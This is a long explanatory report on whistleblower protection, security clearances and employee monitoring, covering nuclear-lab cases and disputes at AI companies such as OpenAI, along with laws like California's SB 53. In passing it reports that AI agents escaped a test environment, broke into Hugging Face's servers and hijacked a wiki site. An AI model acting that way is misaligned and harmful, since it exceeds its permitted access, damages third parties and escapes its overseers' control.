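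The evidence on PPD-19 comes mostly from the intelligence agencies and is worse. In 2018 journalists obtained an unpublished review of 190 reprisal cases at six agencies, written by the intelligence community's inspector general. The agencies had found in favour of the employee once, in a case that took 742 days. Some of the other 189 complaints were surely weak, since an employee in trouble has a reason to claim retaliation, but it is hard to believe that all were.

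### How typical the cases are

Most clearance disputes concern drinking, money or dishonesty, as in the DOE decisions described earlier, and few concern dissent. The five people discussed here became known because they were prominent, went to the press or won in court. Their cases span six decades at institutions that have employed tens of thousands of people, and the argument in the most notorious, Wen Ho Lee's, was about ethnicity rather than opinion.

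Much of the retaliation would not be apparent from the published decisions, though. A case against a critic would appear under personal conduct or the handling of information, as Doyle's might have. Doyle's loss of intelligence access never reached a hearing. The decisions also would not include scientists who read about Oppenheimer or Doyle and decided not to publish.

Reprisals through clearances are probably rare, but many employees probably hear about them. After Doyle's case, officials proposed that employees submit for review anything they wrote about subjects related to their work, even in their own time. Such a rule is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it would also let the laboratory's managers learn who is about to criticize them.

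### Clearances that presidents revoke

In 2025 President Trump began revoking the security clearances of named individuals outside the usual procedures. In January he ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of about 50 former intelligence officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 letter suggesting Russian involvement in a story about Joe Biden's son. In March he added former political opponents and several lawyers. In August the Director of National Intelligence revoked 37 more clearances, including that of Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the National Security Agency who worked on AI.

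In April 2025 Trump signed an order revoking the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election as head of the government's cybersecurity agency. The order also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the private security firm where Krebs then worked, and he resigned within days. An AI company with classified contracts could face the same pressure to part with an outspoken employee.

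Supporters of the revocations argue that access to secrets is a privilege, that former officials rarely need it, and that the Constitution leaves the decision to the president. *Egan* supports much of this. But judges have deferred less when a president states his reasons openly. In 2025 four federal judges struck down orders against law firms that had represented Trump's opponents or causes he disliked. The judges saw the orders, which had told agencies to suspend the lawyers' clearances, as punishment for protected speech. The government appealed.

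Mark Zaid, Doyle's lawyer, was also on the March list. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government not to enforce the revocation against him while his lawsuit continued. Ali reasoned that *Egan* forbids courts to second-guess an agency's judgement about one person, but does not stop them from blocking a revocation made without an individual judgement. The government could still review Zaid's clearance in the normal way. Zaid could show the judge a presidential order naming him, but a scientist whose manager quietly stops sponsoring her access would have no such document.

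## Raising safety concerns at AI companies

An AI company can dismiss a safety researcher within hours and without a hearing, although it cannot revoke her clearance. Her freedom to raise concerns matters to the public because employees see dangers first. They may know how a model behaved in unpublished tests, which safeguards the company postponed, and how long it waited to report an accident.

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki site. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the company knew for months but did not disclose the incident until independent researchers revealed it. During those months, almost no one outside OpenAI could have explained what had happened.

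Outside groups have begun inspecting AI companies, but the companies decide how much the inspectors see. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days to investigate, and critics complained that they had too little time and access. In September Anthropic said it would let evaluators such as METR check its safety practices. Regulators can demand documents, as California's attorney general has done with OpenAI, but they need to know what to ask for.

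People who report problems to outside authorities have usually raised them at work first. According to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, three-quarters of people who won awards for tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had done so. Award winners are the minority whose tips proved useful, so the share may differ among people whose tips were unsuccessful.

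### Exit agreements and the 2024 letter

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he had nearly $2 million in vested equity, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

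Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Even if OpenAI never enforced the clause, the agreements kept information from the public, because outsiders could not tell whether former employees were quiet about safety because they were satisfied or because they had signed an agreement.

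On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. About half signed anonymously, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported.

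The signers objected that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, they wrote, because those laws focus on illegal activity and nobody yet regulated many of the risks they feared. They asked companies to accept four principles:

- No agreement may forbid criticism about risks, and no company may punish critics by withholding money they have earned.
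- Staff can report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
- The company supports open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- The company does not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed. A researcher who publishes test results to prove that a model is dangerous might also reveal how to misuse it. By contrast, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticized the signers for giving few details of what they had seen. But some of them still worked at the companies, and the confidentiality agreements covered those details.

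In July 2024, whistleblowers sent the SEC a narrower complaint that OpenAI's agreements could penalize staff who took concerns to federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower awards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which cites The Washington Post. Federal rules already forbid companies to obstruct reports to the SEC, so this complaint, unlike most of the open letter, alleged a violation of existing law.

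### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Early in 2023, a hacker broke into an online forum used by the company's staff and stole details of its technology, though not from the systems that stored and trained the models. OpenAI told its staff that April, but not the public or the police. According to Huxiu, this was because the hacker had taken no customer data and executives saw no link to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner later sent the board a memo warning that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign powers from stealing its secrets.

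OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024 for leaking information. Fortune (2024) listed him among several people who had recently left the company's safety work. He gave his own account in an interview that June, which the blogger thezvi discussed in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had asked three outside researchers to comment on a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice. He also said the company had told him that the security memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

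Both sides could be partly right. By his own account, Aschenbrenner sent an internal document outside the company, which many employers would treat as a breach of policy even if it contained no secrets. If other researchers did the same without being disciplined, the memo probably affected how OpenAI treated him. Only OpenAI knows how it treated the others, and it has not published that information. The lack of a similar comparison made it hard to judge why Los Alamos dismissed James Doyle.

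### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the time OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room, it dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information in breach of its policies (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish specific allegations or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

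Each of the three has given a different account of the reason.

| Person | What they say about the dismissal |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR; he says that talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email; she says the company gave her that access for recruiting, and that IT staff did not act on her request to remove it |
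| Balesni | He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests |

On 8 October, the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired published a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight groups. They wrote that Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They denied leaking the concerns, published in The Information on 1 September, about whether OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify restricting outside auditors.

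OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has also denied that it is abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three researchers as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. That background makes retaliation plausible, but people who work with outsiders every day also have more chances to break rules about sharing information.

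The public evidence cannot settle the dispute. Nolan notes a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If one of the three researchers sent that to someone not authorized to see it, a spy could have used it, whatever the sender intended. But if Korbak only answered an auditor's questions more fully than his managers wanted, OpenAI dismissed him for being candid with an inspector it had invited in. Huxiu reports that investigators could not read the disappearing messages on the researchers' phones, and all three deny leaking.

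Wang's account, if accurate, also suggests a failure of access control. A company that leaves old permissions in place will find technical breaches in many people's records when it looks. Still, a person can have access to a mailbox without having a reason to open it, and OpenAI has not published what she read or when.

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him at a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. A weapons scientist facing similar allegations would have received a detailed letter and could have asked for a hearing.

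In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. It said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, observe that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. Proving that a dismissal was not retaliation is just as hard for an honest employer.

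### Staff who warned OpenAI about its own security

Other OpenAI employees took their concerns to the company's leaders and directors, as they would under the approved procedures. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report of 4 November based on five people familiar with the matter, describes warnings that began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The staff thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

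Their main complaint was that anyone with access to a single large store of code could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. According to a court filing, the engineer accused of planting the recorder had used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

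OpenAI responds that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled stores, that the main one does not contain model weights, and that it invests heavily in protection against insiders. In August 2026, more than three and a half years after the first warnings but before anyone found the recorder, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote of AI leaders, "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure".

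The five sources are anonymous, and staff at most technology companies could probably name security work that managers postponed. But Aschenbrenner had sent the same board much the same warning, and two years later outside reviewers still rated OpenAI at or below SL3. Staff who raise concerns only internally avoid a dispute over leaking, but managers can acknowledge their concerns without acting on them. These staff are also useful to an insider threat program, because they know where a spy would look.

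### Who may report what in December 2026

No general federal statute protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing, although statutes for particular industries, such as the railroads, protect some of them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets rules for the AI industry that took effect in January 2026.

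California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting a concern if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the state's AI safety law. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, according to the text on FindLaw.

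Both definitions are narrow. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Stolen model weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. An engineer who protects training code might therefore fall outside the definition of a covered employee, even though foreign spies would be very interested in that code.

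Lawyers and journalists disagree about how many people SB 53 covers. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the definition as too narrow. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* gives a broader interpretation, in which any employee is protected when reporting a breach of SB 53, but only the covered group is protected when reporting a catastrophic risk in itself. California's older whistleblower law supports the broader interpretation because it already protects all employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53 made it illegal for developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risks, so any employee who reports such deception is now protected.

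The burden of proof in a lawsuit under SB 53 is nearly the same as under Part 708, which covers employees of DOE contractors. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to the reprisal, the burden shifts to the employer.

The rules elsewhere differ most in whether someone can report a danger that breaks no law.

| Rule | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
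| California, SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Government, superiors, or covered colleagues who can investigate |
| California, general law | All employees | A breach of law | Government, superiors, or colleagues who can investigate |
| New York, general law | Current and former employees, individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
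| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, applicants, former staff | A breach of the AI Act | The company or an authority, and the public under certain conditions |
| Federal bill (not yet law) | AI company employees, and contractors in one version | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Government or the company |

New York's whistleblower law is unusually broad and applies to any employer in the state, so a researcher in an AI company's New York office may have better protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco. The New York researcher must normally try to tell the employer before going to a public body.

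In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a reckless release could be a breach. Staff can report directly to an authority, and the European AI Office has offered an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. They can also go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Someone who meets the conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

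The EU's whistleblower directive works through the national laws of member states, so it would be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer dismissed him. It also does not cover Google DeepMind's head office in London. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, however, protects workers who report, in the public interest, that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law.

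Senator Chuck Grassley, one of the two senators who questioned AI companies about vetting, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, a standard that federal employees have had for decades. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with contractors added, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Congress had not finished the defence bill at the start of December 2026, so neither version was law.

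Other proposals are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 three House members introduced a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill, largely because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). By resigning publicly, the researcher got Congress's attention but lost the access that had made the warning valuable.

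Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gave its staff one more protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A researcher could use it if they believed Anthropic had misled investors about a known danger, but not if they only thought an honestly described risk was too high.

### Contractors, auditors and lawful danger

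Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the same article. A California Legislature analysis confirms that lawmakers removed contractors and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to Transformer, a good lawyer could still argue that the law covers some contractors. Some contractors might see a danger first, such as the workers who label data for Anthropic and used its models without some of the safety filters.

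The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not protect outside evaluators. If METR told the attorney general about something it had found at OpenAI, the law would not stop OpenAI from ending its relationship with METR.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, says California law protects employees who report concerns to the government or within the company, but not those who report them to private groups or the press. Korbak, Balesni and Wang would therefore probably not count as whistleblowers in law, even by their own account of events, unless they can show that OpenAI dismissed them for concerns they raised internally.

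Bullock doubts that the law should protect disclosures to private safety groups. A company could hardly protect secrets if staff could legally give them to any organization that calls itself a safety group, and a foreign intelligence service could set one up. The argument is weaker for disclosures to an auditor such as METR, which OpenAI chose.

The gap for lawful but dangerous conduct has narrowed since the 2024 letter, but it remains. Suppose a tester in San Francisco learns that agents are likely to break out of a test environment and attack another company's servers, as happened to Hugging Face. If she expects ten million dollars of damage and no injuries, the danger is far below California's threshold. She would have to show that the company had broken a law or its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow. If she worked in New York, she would have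 to argue that an attack on servers endangers public health or safety. Grassley's bill would also let her report a threat to national security.

SB 53 would not fully outlaw Kokotajlo's exit agreement. It voids terms that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but a company can still ask departing staff to promise not to criticize it in public.

### What the companies promise their staff

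SB 53 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to let covered employees report anonymously, give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must not send it to that person. Security staff at OpenAI who wrote to the board in 2022 had no right to a reply, which covered employees now have.

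OpenAI has published more than its competitors about how it handles reports. Its 2024 policy began with the duty to report misconduct, while the January 2026 version treats AI safety concerns as a separate category with its own procedure. It also covers retaliation, confidentiality and reporting to outside bodies, and has an appendix of rules for individual countries. OpenAI (2026) says the policy protects employees' rights to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policies.

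AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, had sent OpenAI detailed comments on the earlier version, so it was partly judging its own advice. Drew reached a similar view in The Information article *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

| Company | Published route for safety concerns | Anonymous reports | Access to the board | Exceptions to confidentiality |
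|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Raising Concerns Policy, with its own procedure for AI safety | Yes, through a hotline | Legal minimum | Legally protected disclosures |
| Anthropic | Reports that it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes, to the officer in charge of the policy | Directors hear complaints about that officer | Promise that non-disparagement terms will not block safety criticism |
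| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | Yes, through a helpline | Legal minimum | Legal minimum |
| Meta | General code of conduct | Yes, through a helpline | Legal minimum | Legal minimum |
| xAI | None, according to *Call on AI Companies* | Legal minimum | Legal minimum | Legal minimum |

The entries for Anthropic come from the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised. The appeal also listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral, a French developer, as having no public whistleblowing policy, but it is undated and some of them may have published one since. Anthropic's promise on non-disparagement terms goes further than California law and matters most to staff who are leaving. Its reporting channel is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only breaches of one policy, not concerns that the policy itself is too weak.

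None of these arrangements gives an employee an outside judge. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who raise concerns. Nine months after it revised the policy, the three researchers accused it of retaliation, and OpenAI, which had investigated them itself, decided that the promise did not apply.

Anonymous reporting also protects employees less at companies that divide their staff into small groups. If eight people work on a secret training method and one of them reports a danger in it, managers who read the report can narrow the source to those eight.

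## Does monitoring silence staff

If one of those eight people decides not to report the danger, her silence leaves no record. This makes it hard to measure the chilling effect, the lawful speech and conduct that people give up because they fear consequences. Nobody has published a measurement of how monitoring affects speech at an AI company, so the evidence comes from internet users, nuclear sites and ordinary workplaces.

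There is good reason to expect monitoring to silence some staff, because security teams look for behavior that worried safety researchers also show. According to federal security guidance, "disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues often precede insider crimes, and a researcher trying to stop the release of a dangerous model is likely to show both.

Disgruntlement is a weak warning sign. Resentment was rarely the main motive of the American spies in Herbig's study, and many loyal staff have grievances.

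Employers may soon pay more attention to people who leave on bad terms. The US cybersecurity agency CISA revised its guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, adding advice on AI, remote work and "adverse employee separations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Resigning in protest over safety could easily count as an adverse separation.

### Reading and speaking after the Snowden disclosures

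In June 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from large internet companies. Searching for sensitive subjects remained as legal as before, so researchers could check whether people had become more cautious.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the 2013 Snowden leaks. Independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. Searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5%, according to The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017). The statistics blog StatsChat, in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), noted that the fall in searches that might interest the government was small and appeared only in the United States. It called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words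 "a wild exaggeration".

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney found a much larger effect on Wikipedia. He chose 48 articles that matched the Department of Homeland Security's list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the lines at the time of the leaks.

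| Comparison | Fall in views |
|---|---|
| Average month before and after June 2013 | 19.5% |
| Gap between the trend lines | Over 30% |
| Gap between the trend lines, leaving out the article on Hamas | Just under 25% |

Penney left out the Hamas article because wars in Gaza had sharply raised its readership in two of the months. Leaving it out also changed his conclusion about how long the effect lasted. With the article included, views kept rising after the initial drop. Without it, views grew by about 41,000 a month before the drop and fell by about 26,000 a month afterward.

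The sudden drop is better evidence than the later decline. As The Signpost pointed out, Penney's data covered only desktop computers, and readers were moving to their phones. That shift could explain a gradual fall but hardly the loss of a quarter of the readers at once. Penney compared the articles with other Wikipedia traffic, but he had no true control group, because the surveillance may have affected everyone.

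Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale of one to five, slightly below the middle. Actual readers seem to have reacted more strongly. People may underestimate how much monitoring affects them, so a survey asking staff whether it would silence them could understate the problem.

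Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University studied how surveillance affects people's willingness to speak. She showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about US air strikes in Iraq, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. Most participants supported or tolerated surveillance. Under surveillance, these participants were more willing to speak when they thought others agreed with them and less willing when they thought others disagreed. The pattern was clearest among supporters. Staff who agree that their company needs protection from spies may therefore still hold back when they think colleagues disagree with them.

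People also hold back when nobody is monitoring them. The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they would discuss the Snowden story. Those who thought their online contacts disagreed with them were less likely to say they would share their views, even in person with friends or co-workers.

### How far this applies at work

These studies are about citizens and their government, and the effect of monitoring by an employer could be larger or smaller. It could be larger because a company can dismiss a researcher, who may lose unvested shares or a visa along with the job, while few people who read about dirty bombs on Wikipedia had reason to expect any consequences. It could be smaller because employees agree to monitoring when they are hired and may stop thinking about it, whereas the Snowden leaks were a shock, and because safety staff are paid to find faults.

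Monitoring probably deters staff more from preparing to report a concern than from reporting it. A researcher who emails a concern to her manager identifies herself anyway. Before that, she may need to read incident reports from other teams, compare notes with colleagues and ask a lawyer whether the law protects her. If she fears this will look like spying, she may give up or complain with too little evidence to persuade anyone. Penney's readers are therefore a closer comparison than Stoycheff's Facebook users.

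The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would place interpretability research inside the weight enclaves, where staff would work under intensive monitoring. This makes sense as protection against theft, but the most closely watched staff would then include some of the people most likely to discover that a model is deceiving its users.

### Silence at nuclear sites

At Hanford in Washington state, a DOE contractor is building a plant to turn radioactive waste into glass. In 2011 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, investigated the plant after an engineer who had raised technical concerns lost his post. The board concluded that the behaviour of managers at DOE and the contractor discouraged staff from reporting safety problems promptly. In later surveys that GAO reviewed, at least a quarter of the plant's staff did not agree that they could raise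 concerns without fear.

Ordinary offices may not be very different. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* reports a survey by the AI company Writer in which three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour. The questions differed, and Writer sells AI software to businesses, so the similar figures may be a coincidence.

The safety board blamed Hanford's managers, not surveillance, and a company could have the same problem without any monitoring software. DOE monitored some classified networks and not others, so it was well placed to separate the effects of management and monitoring by comparing how freely staff on each kind of network raised concerns. It has published no such comparison.

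The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal process for employees who disagree with its technical decisions, and its inspector general regularly surveys the staff about safety culture. In a 2018 internal study of reprisal, some employees who had raised differing views said doing so had hurt their careers. A survey of all staff can miss these experiences, because most respondents have never filed a formal disagreement and are guessing what would happen if they did.

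Fear of speaking up matters most when few people know about a danger. Suppose that 37% of staff would keep quiet, which is the share who did not agree in the least favourable Hanford result. If only one engineer notices a fault, there is a 37% chance that nobody reports it. If five notice it and decide independently, the chance is below 1%. In practice, colleagues who share a bad manager tend to keep quiet together, so the real chance would be higher. Compartmentalization reduces the number of people who could notice a fault, which makes each person's willingness to speak more important.

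Staff may also stay silent because they doubt that anyone would act on a report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri, 2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 40% had to overcome fear of retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Either figure could be as high as 80%. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half. All 30 spoke up, so the cases cannot show how many others stayed silent, but they suggest that limits on monitoring would help little at a company where staff expect managers to ignore their reports.

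### Whether monitoring prevents misconduct

Monitoring might be worth some lost speech if it made staff behave better, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those who were monitored were more likely to ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. Because employers may monitor workplaces that already have problems, the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave about 200 people a set of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and that half cheated more.

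Thiel's explanation is that people who know they are being watched feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect weakened when employees thought their employer treated them fairly. Cheating on a short task is very different from selling model weights, though, and a sense of responsibility is unlikely to deter a spy who has already decided to steal.

Monitoring can work well against a specific offence. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiting staff. Detectable theft fell by 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%, perhaps because staff put more effort into serving customers. The software detected a few known ways of manipulating bills, just as an alarm on the bulk copying of model weights detects one kind of act. General surveillance of messages and working hours is closer to what Thiel studied.

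A 2022 meta-analysis of 70 samples found a small positive correlation (0.09) between electronic monitoring and misconduct. Monitoring therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in misconduct, and it does not generally make honest staff dishonest. The analysis also found that monitoring slightly increased stress and slightly reduced job satisfaction.

Treating staff well may do more than monitoring to prevent insider incidents. In 2016 Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed organizations that work on insider threats and found fewer incidents where staff felt that their employer valued and supported them. The survey was small, and the cause could run the other way, since a company may become a harsher place to work after a theft. The university's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* recommends monitoring staff and combining data from several sources,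 but also organizing work to reduce stress and mistakes.

### What AI company staff have said and done

Staff at AI companies have become more outspoken while the companies have been hiring more investigators. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The "right to warn" letter two years earlier had 13 signers.

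The 2026 letter is good evidence that monitoring has not stopped staff from taking part in public debate. It is weaker evidence about whether monitoring stops them from reporting a particular danger, because each person signed alongside more than 1,100 others and did not need to reveal a test result or accuse a manager. The number of signatures also does not show how many people wanted to sign but decided not to.

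Staff also talk to outsiders in private. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a US government-commissioned report whose co-author said the level of concern among AI company staff was "difficult to overstate". In November 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

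Monitoring may therefore lead some staff to take their concerns outside the company instead of silencing them. An employee who believes that investigators read the company's chat system can call a reporter on her own phone. Beri found that whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent, outside recipients as their cases went on. For an AI company, this is worse for security than an internal complaint, since a reporter, unlike the company's safety team, has no duty to protect its secrets.

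Contracts can restrain staff even without monitoring software. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that employees at Google DeepMind in London are increasingly frustrated by confidentiality terms that limit what they can say publicly about AI. Their complaints to journalists suggest that the restraint is incomplete.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. These figures are hard to rely on because the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% could include people who let a colleague's inflated sales claim pass. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than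 the staff of the few frontier companies.

When Movchan asked why, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. Neither answer is about monitoring, although a company could use monitoring to find out whom to punish. About 72% said they would support a pause in AI capabilities, which suggests that the survey attracted people who were already worried, or that such worry is very common in the industry.

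The campaign group AIWI is running a more careful survey with Coventry University, open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers their concerns, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they know of for doing so. AIWI tells people to answer on a personal device and a private network, as a precaution against monitoring that could keep them from replying. The group plans to publish a report.

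AIWI's survey will probably not establish whether monitoring keeps staff silent. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and AIWI does not compare companies, so readers will not be able to check whether answers vary with how closely each company monitors its staff. People with a grievance may also be more willing to answer a campaign group's survey.

The companies disclose their rules for raising concerns more readily than the results of those rules. At least four told the Future of Life Institute, for its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that they protect people who report in good faith, even if they aren't certain a violation occurred. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies xAI's safety framework as the only one that mentions surveying employees, but the survey covers their forecasts of AI progress, not whether they feel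 free to object. No frontier company has published how many staff raised a safety concern in a year, how many kept one to themselves, or whether either number changed after it increased monitoring.

### What a direct test would look like

A company could test whether monitoring silences staff the next time it introduces monitoring software. Large firms often install such software one department at a time. If the company chose the order at random, outside researchers could compare departments that already had the software with similar ones still waiting for it. The waiting departments would be the control group that Penney's study lacked.

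To test whether monitoring silences staff, researchers should ask them anonymously whether they had a safety concern in the past six months, whether they told anyone, and if not, why. They should then calculate the share of people with a concern who raised it. Counting reports would not be enough, because the number could fall simply because there were fewer dangers to report.

Suppose that share is normally 60% and monitoring reduces it to 50%. The researchers would need about 390 people with concerns in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If three in ten staff have had a concern, that means about 1,300 replies per group, or 2,600 in all. A company of 5,000 would get that many if just over half its staff replied. At the 5% response rate of some DOE surveys, it would get 250 replies, far too few to detect the difference reliably.

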